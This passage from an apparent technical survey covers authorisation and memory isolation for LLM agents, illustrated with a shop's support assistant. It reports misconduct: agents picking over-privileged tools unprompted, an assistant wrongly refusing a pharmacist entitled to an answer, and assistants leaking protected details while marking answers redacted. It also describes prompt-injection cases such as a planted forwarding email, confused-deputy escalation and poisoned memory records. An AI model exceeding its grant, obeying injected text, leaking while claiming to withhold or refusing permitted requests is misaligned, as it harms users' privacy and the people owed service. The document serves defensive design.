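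Once the shop has written the baseline, the system should refuse everything else by default. Silverlock's design allows a tool call only if the task's policy names it. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). The shop must also check that the credentials it issues are limited to the access in the baseline.

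### Five levels of control

A program outside the model has to enforce the baseline, because injected text can lead the model to ignore an instruction in its prompt. Silverlock would therefore put the controls in the host and in the network. The network can restrict which outside addresses the agent's software may contact, so it may still block a bad call that a bug in the host lets through.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can narrow access: the tools the agent can see, each call it makes, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and what the agent passes to sub-agents.

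**Tools visible.** The host can leave a tool off the list it gives the model, so the shop's assistant never has to see the customer export tool. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits the tools in advance, then shows the agent only the ones it needs at each step.

Hiding a tool removes it from the model's context, but the host still has to decide whether to run each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of three widely available agent-building kits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call before running it. If the shop gave its assistant a refund tool through such a kit, the assistant could refund any order unless the shop added a check. The paper proposes ScopeGate, a checker that blocks any call it cannot authorise.

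**Arguments.** A check can also examine the values in a call. For example, the order lookup might run only for the current customer's number, and the refund tool only for sums up to £20. Progent, a policy system for agents, applies conditions like these. The host must then send exactly the request it checked. Silverlock points out that DPoP, a standard for proving that a caller is entitled to use a token, covers a request's address and method but not its contents, so a valid proof doesn't show that the refund amount is unchanged.

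**Data returned.** The lookup could report that a parcel has left the warehouse without returning the customer's card number. Deciding what to withhold can be difficult. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is marked "weekly", the agent can infer part of next week's schedule.

**Delegation.** An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent. The shop's assistant might ask one to translate a reply into French, which requires the text of the reply but no access to orders. Each transfer should reduce the permissions or leave them the same, which security engineers call attenuation. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that enforce this cryptographically, so a sub-agent that delegates further cannot pass on more permissions than it received.

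In CapScope, a system for coding agents from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the host limits the access available for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. The agent later proposes how much of that access each sub-agent should have. If injected text misleads the agent at that point, a sub-agent may receive more access than its part of the task needs, but not more than the limit for the whole task.

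Attenuation offers less protection when agents have separate grants and send each other requests, because an agent with little access can ask another to do what it cannot. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a confused deputy attack. The paper's system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and database, tracks the chain of messages and calls between them, and blocks chains that its policy forbids. None of the benchmark attacks succeeded against it, and it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates tools from one another, reduced task success by up to 34 per cent.

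However, these results cover only attacks. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, but the models in ToolPrivBench often chose tools with more privilege than the task needed without any attack.

### From calls to resources

To check a call's arguments, a system must map them to the data they refer to. A calendar call may give its start and end times as two ten-digit numbers, so a rule about "June" can't be applied to them directly. In AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, each application supplies the mapping.

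The application arranges its data as a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, so `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with "read" lets the agent see the events in June 2026. Suppose the agent has only this permission and asks for events from 20 June to 10 July. AC4A intercepts the call and gives its name and arguments to a function written by the application's developer. The function returns the permissions the call needs, which here might be read access to June and to July.

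AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has from those the call needs. The call goes ahead only if nothing remains. Here July remains, so AC4A blocks the call and can show the user which permission is missing. AC4A makes this comparison separately for each action, so permission to read June does not let the agent create an event on 29 June.

Developers can choose how precise the translation is. For a call that covers 1 January to 15 February, the function could list 46 days or round up to two whole months. Rounding up is safe, but the user then has to grant all of February before the agent can read half of it. A function that wrongly returned only January would be dangerous, because AC4A cannot independently detect that the call also reads February.

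Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A using GPT-5.4-mini on a simple game and a flight booking that involved an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user allowed the agent to read June in the calendar, AC4A blocked a request for July and an attempt to add an event. The agent could search for flights once it had permission to read them, but it could not book flight DL 1847 until the user allowed that booking, and it could not read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately. The checks worked in these cases, but the demonstration provides no rate for completed tasks or mistaken decisions.

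The available permissions can also be too coarse for the rule someone wants. In the researchers' calendar, "write" covers both changing and deleting events, so an agent with permission to move one meeting could also delete another on the same day. AC4A permissions also cannot yet compare amounts, so to allow purchases under $200, a developer has to define them as a separate type of resource. The shop would have the same problem with its £20 refund limit.

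Agents that use a web browser present a further problem because they act by clicking on parts of a page. Unlike a tool call, a click does not specify an operation and its arguments. Clicking the same place on the screen might open a menu on one page and buy a ticket on another, so the application's function has nothing to translate.

AC4A controls the page instead. A configuration file maps the page's buttons and other elements to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides any elements the agent lacks permission to use. In the booking test, the calendar appeared after the user granted permission to read June, but the button for saving an event stayed hidden.

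Elements that the file does not mention remain visible. This saves work, since most headings and logos need no protection, but it reverses the principle of fail-safe defaults. If a site added a "delete all" button, the agent could use it until someone updated the file. These translations also need updating when sites change their code, and Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

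### The smallest permissions for a plan

AC4A enforces permissions but does not determine which ones an agent should have. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates them from the agent's plan. It works with services that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect one application to another without sharing her password. These services divide access into scopes, and each scope permits a set of methods, which are the operations that programs can call.

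MiniScope uses the service's public documentation to arrange the scopes in a hierarchy. Scope B sits above scope A if B permits every method in A and some others. The hierarchy can differ from what the names suggest. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.Read` does not sit below `Mail.ReadWrite`.

Before it acts, the agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then uses optimisation to choose a set of scopes that together permit every call in the plan. It adds up the number of methods each scope permits and chooses the set with the lowest total, counting a method twice if two scopes in the set permit it.

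Suppose a plan contains two calls. Scope A permits the first call and one other method, scope B permits the second call and three others, and scope C permits both calls and three others. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately would give the agent A and B, which together permit six methods. MiniScope would choose C, which permits five. Such choices arise often, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available by more than one route through the hierarchy.

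If the agent doesn't already have the chosen scopes, MiniScope asks the user to approve the missing ones. The agent receives a session token, which it attaches to each call. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions and forwards it only if it is allowed. It forwards the call with the user's real credential, which the agent never receives.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, from Notion with 32 methods to Slack with 247, using user requests written by language models. They then gave the same plans to five models and asked each to choose the minimum scopes. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and the open models in 20 to 34 per cent. Some answers were too narrow to complete the plan and others too broad. In tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12 per cent more methods than MiniScope's,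 and Qwen3-30B's permitted more than twice as many. These tasks took 4.91 seconds without any permission check, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

The models' scores measure agreement with MiniScope's own definition of the minimum, which counts a scope's methods without considering what they do. A scope with one method for deleting files therefore ranks as smaller than a scope with three for reading them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that there may also be two minimal solutions, neither of which contains the other. One scope might let the shop's assistant read everything about a single customer, while another lets it read the delivery dates of all customers. A formula can rank one below the other, but the shop still has to decide whether the ranking reflects the harm each could cause.

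The researchers also examined the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude use other services. They compared the methods each connector's permissions allowed with the number allowed by the smallest permissions that would support its advertised tools. Six connectors asked for too much:

| Connector | Methods allowed | Methods under MiniScope |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
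| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |

In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only read features, but their permissions also allowed changes and deletions. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

Even the smallest scope may allow too much. Slack's permission to send messages typically covers everyone in a workspace, so MiniScope would not stop injected text from changing the recipient of an approved message. Google Calendar has separate scopes for reading public events and the user's own events, but MiniScope treats them as equivalent because they permit the same methods. MiniScope therefore cannot express a rule limiting an agent to reading public events.

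MiniScope starts an agent with no permissions, so the agent often has to ask the user for access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 per cent of the user's tasks required a confirmation, depending on how the simulated user answered. A user who allowed a scope permanently had to confirm less often, but the agent kept the access. The evaluation did not measure how many tasks the agent completed or how many attacks it resisted.

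### Limits derived from the task

MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan, so injected text that changes the plan also changes the permissions the agent requests. The user then has to notice that something is wrong. Another approach is to set the limits before the agent reads anything untrusted.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) does this with a system called Conseca. It gives a separate language model the user's request and some trusted information, such as colleagues' addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. The model writes a policy for the task, with a reason for each rule, and ordinary code checks the agent's commands against it. Text injected into an email cannot alter the rules because the model writing them does not receive that text.

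In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer urgent messages about work. The policy forbids deletion and allows the agent to send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject. These rules would stop the agent from sending Alice's files to a stranger. They would also block a reply to an urgent message whose subject is "Server down", so a rule that looks sensible can be too strict.

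Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 email and file tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that prevented all changes. Conseca sometimes blocked steps that were useful but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent failed to find another way.

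The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent obeyed even when the user had asked it only to sort her mail. Conseca prevented this in every task except the one in which the user told the agent to perform the tasks in her urgent emails. That instruction was broad enough that forwarding the messages could count as following it. These results are encouraging, but the test used only one planted email.

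AgenTRIM and PAuth also tailor an agent's access to its task, but at different levels. AgenTRIM limits which tools the agent can see at each step, while Conseca's rules can also restrict a command's arguments. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth as dividing a task into slices and using them to limit what the agent may do, though the slices will be vague if the task is vague.

Suppose an employee at the shop tells the assistant to "sort out the kettle complaint". The assistant might need to explain a charge, issue a refund or send a replacement. Allowing all three gives it too much access, but guessing which one the employee meant may block the action she wanted. If she asks it to refund the second £30 charge on a particular order, the system can limit it to a £30 refund on that order.

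Sometimes the user cannot be more precise. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of an agent asked to carry out whatever tasks a manager has requested by email. Conseca's policy model does not read the email, so it cannot predict which permissions those tasks will need. The agent could start with permission to open the manager's email and request any further permissions after reading it.

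## Dividing memory into partitions and controlling reads across them

An agent's starting access includes whatever it can recall. The shop may restrict its assistant to the current customer's orders, but this protects little customer information if the assistant can also search its notes on every earlier conversation. When the customer who was charged twice for a kettle mentions her neighbour, the neighbour's complaint may be in the same database as her own. The shop must therefore decide how to divide the assistant's memory and which parts each task can read.

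### From a conversation into memory and back

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a memory service for agents. *Fine-grained access control for Memory* lists the operations a record goes through. When the customer reports the double charge, the host saves her message as an event, with one identifier for her (AWS calls her the actor) and another for the session. An extraction job then turns events into shorter memory records, which might include one saying that she wants refunds sent to her card. Each record belongs to a namespace, a path like a folder's. If she writes again next month, the host searches for the records closest in meaning to her new message and adds them to the context.

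The shop can place a check at any of these steps, but the checks catch different mistakes. A check on saving determines which partition the event goes into. A check on extraction can stop the service from combining two customers' conversations in one record, and a check on the search determines which partitions the host looks in. The shop could also inspect the assistant's reply before sending it, but by then the model has already read the data. Liu (2026) argues in *Authorization Before Context* that removing a fact from the reply cannot undo this. Testing the replies can also miss the problem, because a model may give an acceptable answer after reading data it should not have received.

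Mistakes made when saving data are especially hard to catch later. If the host files the neighbour's complaint under the customer's name, every later check will treat it as the customer's.

### Five kinds of partition

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group, depending on which boundaries matter for the work. The shop might use them like this:

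| Partition | What the shop could keep there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The order number under discussion | Only the current chat, so the assistant forgets it afterwards |
| User | A customer's delivery preferences and past complaints | Any later chat with that customer |
| Tenant | All records for one client company, if the shop runs support for several | Everyone in that company |
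| Agent | Lessons about using the courier's tracking tool | The support assistant, whichever customer it is serving |
| Group | Notes on a fault in the payment page | The staff working on the fault |

The shop will usually need several of these partitions together, because a tenant partition separates two companies but doesn't separate one company's customers, and an agent partition mixes the data of everyone the agent serves.

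Even a separate partition for each user can be too broad. Liu points out that one person may talk to an agent both alone and in a group, and a label with only the user's name doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose the customer asks the assistant about a birthday present for her husband, and she and her husband later join a chat with it about a late delivery. Both conversations are in her partition, so a search of it during the group chat could reveal the present to him.

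AWS's general rule is to make access across partitions "the exception you must explicitly grant". This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to memory. The rule still allows shared partitions. AWS's examples are product information that every support agent reads, working notes for a team, and intermediate results that cooperating agents exchange. Each shared partition should have its own name, such as `/support-agent/shared/product-knowledge`, and the shop should grant access only to the agents that need it. A shared partition is appropriate when everyone who can read it is entitled to everything in it.

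Sharing memory can considerably improve an agent's work. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents working for simulated users a mixture of programming, spreadsheet and other tasks over three rounds, and let most of them save lessons between rounds. By the third round, agents without memory passed 72.0 per cent of tasks, agents whose memory was private to one user and one agent passed 77.6 per cent, and agents with a single store open to everyone passed 85.5 per cent. A version of the paper's own system, MIXUA, did best at 89.8 per cent. MIXUA sorts lessons into four partitions, for one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody. On tasks that no agent had tried before, MIXUA scored 10.1 percentage points higher than agents without memory, and the single open store scored 5.5 points higher.

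Methods that an agent saves for a group can reveal what one member is working on. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes an assistant that serves a research group and keeps a shared "playbook" of methods that work. It learns one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. When a colleague later asks what the group has been doing, the assistant summarises the playbook and reveals the direction of the scientist's unpublished work.

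Models are poor at keeping such things apart by themselves. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, built a benchmark of 265 scenarios in which one system works for a whole team, for instance to schedule a meeting or plan a patient's discharge. Every fact has a label that lists who may see it. In one set of runs, each user had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a coordinator passed messages between the agents, and a prompt told them to give priority to privacy. The researchers then varied the memory:

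| Memory | Restricted facts exposed to a wrong user (%) | Needed facts gathered (%) | Messages between agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.0 | 58.9 | 12.7 |
| A private store for each agent | 10.1 | 54.3 | 12.3 |
| Private stores plus a shared one | 36.5 | 65.5 | 6.1 |
| A shared store only | 34.8 | 66.4 | 5.7 |

Adding a shared store more than tripled the exposure, although each agent still had a private store it could have used. The agents sent fewer messages because they could look facts up instead of asking for them, and they gathered somewhat more of what they needed.

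The benchmark counts a fact as exposed if, in any of three runs, it is put in a store that the wrong user's agent can read, even if nobody reads it. The percentages therefore measure what could leak. They also come from a shared store that every agent could read and change, so they are evidence against letting the model decide where to store facts, but not against shared partitions with enforced limits. In a smaller test with 36 scenarios, adding the strongest privacy instruction only reduced exposure with both kinds of store from 54.7 to 40.6 per cent. It also reduced the share of needed facts that the agents gathered from 93.2 to 63.2 per cent.

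### Enforcing the limits at the shop

To keep customers' memories separate, the shop can start with a path template such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`. The service replaces `{actorId}` with the current customer's identifier on each call, so the shop does not have to create each customer's path by hand. AWS's design takes the identifier from the session. If the model could fill it in, an injected instruction might lead it to use another customer's identifier.

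The second layer is the AWS role, which lists the operations and resources the assistant can use. If the support assistant's role covers only paths that begin with `/support-agent/`, the service rejects a request for the personnel assistant's memory, even if the path is correct. But the assistant uses the same role for every customer, so the role has to cover both neighbours' partitions and can't stop the assistant from reading one neighbour's partition while talking to the other neighbour.

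For that the shop needs a rule about the customer. When she signs in, the shop's identity provider issues a signed token with a field called `sub`, short for subject, which identifies her. The host attaches this token to each memory request. A gateway in front of the memory service then applies policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. The central condition is:

`context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")`

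The gateway compares the customer whose memory the request names with the customer in the token. If the assistant requests a neighbour's past messages during a customer's chat about a kettle, the two differ and the gateway refuses. Nothing the model writes outside the request affects the comparison.

The gateway refuses any request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids something overrides one that permits it. Suppose the shop lets its fraud team read all complaint histories but forbids anyone to read those of the shop's own employees. If a fraud analyst asks for a colleague's history, the gateway refuses, whichever policy came first. If someone approves the assistant's request to see the neighbour's complaint, the shop can add a policy that permits only that operation on that partition.

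This setup leaves room for mistakes because one rule cannot cover every operation. The comparison works for events because a request to list them includes the actor. Searches of the extracted records use a namespace instead, so the shop needs another rule that compares the namespace with a path in the customer's token. The operation that fetches a single record has only the memory and record identifiers in its address, so a rule has nothing there to match to a customer. The safest course is to leave that operation off the permitted list.

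AWS's batch operations create, update or delete many records in one request. The shop's Cedar policies can't check those records one by one, so they can only allow or deny each operation as a whole. These operations don't read memory, but a faulty batch could write one customer's data into another's partition, where later reads of it would look legitimate.

Other mistakes block too much. If a policy refers to a field that a request doesn't contain, the gateway rejects the request, and AWS warns that nothing flags this when someone creates the policy. Many companies also identify customers by an internal number that doesn't match the `sub` field. They can add that number to the token, separate customers by namespace instead, or use the provider's identifier for new records, which means running both schemes for a time. AWS advises testing any of these options first in a mode that logs decisions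 without enforcing them.

Partitions also limit the damage from false records. An attacker could write a message that gets the extraction job to save "this shop refunds without asking questions". In the attacker's own partition, the record can affect only his chats, but in the shared product notes it would affect replies to everyone. The shop can therefore let the assistant read those notes but not change them.

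AWS also suggests signing sensitive records with a secret key and checking the signature on each read. This would detect a record altered in the database, but not the attacker's message, which the service would have signed as usual.

### When the system has the wrong user

A partition rule protects the right person only if the system knows who is asking. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a central program, the kernel, handles all memory operations, so individual agents don't have to apply the privacy rules. Each record specifies its user, the agent that owns it, and a sharing policy. Other agents can read it only if the policy is "shared". If the policy is missing or malformed, the kernel treats the record as private.

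To determine whose records to search, the kernel first checks the request for a user identifier. If there is none, it falls back on the most recently registered session, then a registry of previously recorded users, and finally the requesting agent's own identifier. Lum and Zhang recognise the danger that a malicious agent might register itself as another user's latest session before the real session does. The kernel would then apply its privacy rule correctly, but to the wrong user's memory.

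In 450 reported trials with every record set to private, no agent received another agent's records. This shows that the default works in ordinary use, but it is little evidence about attacks, because the researchers ran no adversarial queries and did not test the race to register a session. The private setting also left the assistant with almost no information to use. With GPT-4o, its use of the customer's profile scored 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.69 when the agents shared profile and task records. In those shared trials, the kernel retrieved 1,798 items, none of which were conversation records, the type it keeps private by default.

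The signed token in AWS's design is harder to fake than a session registration, but the host still has to attach the right one. AWS notes that the caller is typically the agent or the software behind it, and that it may send either the user's token or the agent's own. If the shop's host sent the assistant's own token, the `sub` field would identify the assistant, and the rule could no longer distinguish between customers. If two customers were chatting at the same time and the host attached one's token to the other's request, the gateway would open the wrong partition with no sign of an error. Until a customer signs in, the host should not guess who she is and should use only the help pages and other public information.

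### Checking before the search

Suppose the assistant's memory holds 10,000 records, 50 of which belong to the current customer, and the host adds the ten best matches to the context. The host could search all 10,000 and then remove other people's records, or search only the customer's 50. Both methods follow the same rule about who may read what, but they produce very different results.

If ownership were unrelated to how well a record matched, the ten results from the full search would include an average of 10 × 50/10,000 = 0.05 of her records. In about 95 searches out of 100, the filter would remove all ten results, and the assistant would respond as if it had no records of her. The host would have to fetch 2,000 results to get ten of hers on average. When it searches only her partition, it always gets the ten best matches among her 50 records.

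A real search would be more likely to find her records than these odds suggest if her message mentioned something distinctive, such as her order number. But if she described a common complaint, like a double charge, hundreds of other customers' records might match at least as well as hers.

Filtering afterwards is also less safe, because the host has already collected ten records, nearly all about other people, and a single fault in the filter would pass them to the model. Even a working filter can reveal information. If the host reports that it removed seven results, the assistant can infer that other customers have made similar complaints.

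Liu's system applies access limits inside the query when it searches its long-term summaries, so that permitted records fill the context. For its graph of people, things and the links between them, the system has to fetch records first and then drop those the current readers may not see. When someone looks up a graph entry directly, the system returns the same "not found" answer whether the entry is off limits or doesn't exist.

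Lum and Zhang's kernel combines the two approaches. It searches for one user's records, removes those the requesting agent isn't allowed to see, then ranks the rest and applies its limit of ten. Because the limit comes last, the removed records don't take up any of the ten places in the context.

The rule that Liu applies at this point would also solve the problem of the birthday present. Each record keeps its audience, which is the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. Let V(C) be the people who can see the current conversation and Aud(F) the audience of a fact F. The system may add the fact to the context only if

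V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

so everyone now present must have been in the original audience. The record about the present has only the customer in its audience, apart from the agent's owner, who belongs to every audience in Liu's design. The assistant can use it when she is alone but not after her husband joins. A record from their joint chat is available in both situations. If the system can't establish who is present, it acts as though everyone were and uses only public records.

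Liu proves that under this rule a smaller group can always draw on at least as many records as a larger one, and that no record reaches anyone outside its audience. This also holds for planted text, because its audience depends on where it came from, not on what it contains. Planted text can still mislead the people in that audience.

In tests with 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context, and all 16 cases that should have fallen back to public information did so. As Liu acknowledges, the rule guarantees this result if the software applies it correctly, so the tests check whether the software does that and do not measure resistance to real attackers. The comparison systems were bound to leak because they returned every fact in the scenario. The design also depends on the messaging system correctly reporting who is in the conversation.

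An earlier system, Collaborative Memory by Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), also filters a shared store before the model reads from it. According to Liu, it keeps a map of which users may use which agents and which agents may use which resources, and it removes the parts of records that a reader isn't allowed to see. This suits a company that already maintains such a map for its staff, but Liu's audiences suit conversations better because nobody has to write a policy for each new group chat.

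### Memories with several sources

Deciding who may read a record is harder when it draws on more than one person's data. Suppose the extraction job reads both neighbours' complaints and notes that two customers in the same street were charged twice for a kettle. The note is useful to the shop, but either customer who read it would learn about the other. A cautious rule lets someone read a derived record only if they may read all of its sources. Each complaint is open only to the customer who made it and the support staff, so only the support staff may read the note.

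This is a case of information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries a label, anything made from it inherits a label, and code compares labels before the data moves. Bhattarai and Vu describe a scheme that uses three labels (untrusted, internal and confidential) and checks the source's label against the destination's. If the extraction job used one internal document and one confidential one, the record would be confidential, and the check would keep it out of a partition for internal material.

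Labels depend on knowing where each fact came from, and summaries often don't preserve that information. In Liu's graph store, a summary of a person or product can combine facts from several conversations without recording which conversation each fact came from. The system can't check such a summary fact by fact, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone except the agent's owner. Liu accepts that this blocks some harmless material.

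A simpler method is to give everything from a session the same label, based on the session's most sensitive item and its least trustworthy one. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback with a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. The preference is trusted and public, the email is trusted and secret, and the excerpt is untrusted and public. A single label for the session has to be untrusted and secret, which makes even the harmless preference nearly unusable.

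Their system, AgentKernel, labels each memory separately. It divides the conversation into segments by source, works out which segments support each new memory, and looks for the least restrictive label that fits those segments, so the preference can remain trusted and public. But if the system attributes a memory to the wrong segment, the label may be too loose. An attacker could encourage this error, for example by writing a web page that imitates the user's phrasing. A label for the whole session does not have this weakness. Zou and colleagues accept the risk to keep memory usable, and rely on separate limits on the agent's tools if a label is wrong.

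The shop can use a single label for some sessions and not others. In a chat with one customer, nearly everything is about her, so a single label does little harm. It would do much more harm when a member of staff reviews 30 complaints in an afternoon, because the assistant could not reuse a general point about the payment page without treating it as 30 people's private data.

Wang and colleagues' MIXUA splits each session into a protected stream and a reusable one, and gives each to a separate writer. This avoids asking a model to label its own records. Material from the protected stream can go only into that user's own partitions. To test this, they planted private facts in files the agents were working on, such as a half-finished loan application. They found one of these facts in a partition where it did not belong in at most 0.02 per cent of their checks.

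That rate is very low, but the agents opened a planted file in no more than 26 per cent of MIXUA's attempts, so there was often nothing to leak. Users' preferences about document layout appeared in other users' memory in 0.9 to 4.8 per cent of checks, depending on the version. The separation also depends on how well the system first sorts the material into the two streams.

The shop often needs only the general lesson, such as "The payment page can charge twice after a time-out". This mentions neither neighbour and could go into the shared product notes once a member of staff has checked it. Gupta and colleagues tested a similar change of wording. One of their facts was that a colleague had an oncology appointment from ten to eleven, although the task required only that he was unavailable. With the original wording, a single agent disclosed 18.0 per cent of the facts that were inappropriate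 to share. A warning that the details were sensitive reduced this only to 16.5 per cent, but supplying a version without the private detail reduced it to 4.9 per cent. However, the researchers knew in advance what each task required, whereas whoever rewrites the shop's notes will have to work that out.

### Changed permissions and deleted facts

A correct label can become out of date. Suppose the shop's sales team is allowed to read a supplier's contract, and the assistant that helps them saves a summary of it. A month later the company restricts the contract to its finance department. If the host copied the contract's permissions when it saved the summary, the sales team can still get the contents from the assistant's memory. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same weakness in reusing the result of an earlier check.

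Alternatively, the host can look up the contract's current permissions before each use of the summary. The restriction then takes effect at once. But every read depends on another system, and the host has to refuse the read if that system is down or the contract no longer exists. The summary must also keep a link to each document it draws on, and the host has to check them all.

The shop could use both methods. The host could use copied permissions to quickly narrow a search of thousands of records, then check the ten best matches against the live source before adding them to the context. This would catch permissions that have become stricter. Until the host updated its copies, it would miss records that have become more widely available, but that error would only withhold records the agent is now allowed to read. For harmless material such as old product notes, updating the copies daily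 would probably be enough.

Conversations need different treatment from documents. Under Liu's rule the audience never changes, so someone who joins a team later can't see what the group said before, and someone who leaves can still have the assistant recall what she heard. This is reasonable for a chat, since she was there, but would be wrong for the contract, which the company may have restricted because someone changed jobs. Liu leaves tests with outdated labels to future work.

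Deletion raises the same problem. AWS has separate operations for deleting an event and deleting a memory record, so when a customer asks the shop to forget a conversation, the shop may also need to find and delete the records that came from it. During consolidation, AWS's service marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. This helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it also means that a replaced record may still exist.

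*GATEMEM* (2026) tests assistants while facts, permissions and deletions change. It has 91 long episodes in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions from people who have different rights. Some questions have a legitimate answer. Others come from someone who may not have the information, or ask about something a person has told the assistant to forget. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

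| Setting and method | Legitimate questions answered (%) | Access violations (%) | Forgetting failures (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical, full history in context | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Medical, ordinary search | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Medical, search with access policy | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| Office, full history in context | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Office, ordinary search | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| Office, search with access policy | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 |

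No method did well on all three measures. Adding information about the requester and the access policy to the search reduced violations in all four settings, but the assistant also answered fewer legitimate questions in every setting except the office. In one medical case, the assistant, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, refused to tell a pharmacist which medicines a patient was taking, although the pharmacist was entitled to know.

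Other assistants disclosed information while appearing to withhold it. When a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, one assistant marked its answer as redacted but named the protected type of chart. Another common failure was answering yes or no when asked whether a deleted instruction had said a particular thing.

In the medical setting of *GATEMEM*, the assistant with the full history committed fewer violations than the one that searched for a few relevant records. Permission changes and requests to forget are messages in the same history as the facts, so a search can find a diagnosis and miss the later message that restricts who may hear it. Tests with different numbers of search results support this explanation for the difference, because short lists often lacked what the assistant needed to decide whether to withhold an answer.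 The shop can avoid this failure by keeping permissions and deletions in a separate register that the host consults on every read, so the assistant never has to find them among its memories.

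## Handling a request for more access

If the host finds the assistant has no right to read the neighbour's complaint, it refuses the read. The assistant can then drop the idea or request more access. The same steps work for a request for a new data source, a wider tool scope or another memory partition. The system checks whether the call goes beyond the grant, looks for a plan that stays within it, and compares the request with the ceiling, the set of operations and combinations of access that no request can obtain. It sends any request that remains after these checks to someone who can decide, sets a time limit on any new access, and revokes it afterwards.

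### Choices and expansions

If the assistant may refund the duplicate charge on order 4417, the grant also lets it work out which of the two charges is the duplicate. Refunding the delivery fee as well would expand the grant, even if the customer had a good case for it.

Zhou and Zhang hold that a choice within a grant needs suitable evidence, while expanding the grant needs approval from someone with the authority to change it. Limiting the answers a source can give doesn't give it that authority. In their example, a workflow accepts only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft may leave the company. The answer contains very little information, but a wrong "yes" releases a confidential document, so the system has to check that whoever answered was entitled to approve the release. An owner can also authorise some changes to an agent's work in advance, for instance by letting it follow a manager's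 task list as long as it keeps to a fixed set of actions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, supply a test that a program can apply without a model's judgement. Take the set of all tool calls, with their arguments, that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows the old one if

allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P)

P′ is an expansion if it allows even one call that P blocks, so a policy can look tighter and still expand access. If the shop replaces "refund any sum up to £20" with "refund exactly £30", the assistant has fewer options, but it can now make a £30 refund, which the old policy blocked.

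There are too many possible recipients and amounts to compare the two sets call by call. Progent instead turns both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. This check doesn't use a language model, so injected text can't influence the result. But it compares only tool names and arguments, so it would miss a tool that had started to send its data somewhere new.

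### Looking for a plan that fits

Before requesting more access, the agent should look for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has (Zhou and Zhang's condition A(π) ⊆ G). If the standard for an adequate plan is too low, the agent can always stay within its grant by doing the job badly, but if it is very high, the agent can justify almost any access.

For the kettle complaint, the assistant could read the billing database, which its grant doesn't cover, or ask the customer for a photograph of her bank statement, which needs no new access. The photograph would be enough to explain a pending charge, but the shop would not want to issue a refund based on it, so a refund needs the billing record.

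When two adequate plans expose different things and neither is better under every policy, Zhou and Zhang favour keeping both as options and stating what each would expose.

Sometimes an agent can't tell what it needs until it has looked around. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request. The shop could let the assistant list the tables in the billing database without opening them. If the list showed one table of card charges and another of full card numbers, the assistant could request access to the charges alone.

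### Checking the ceiling

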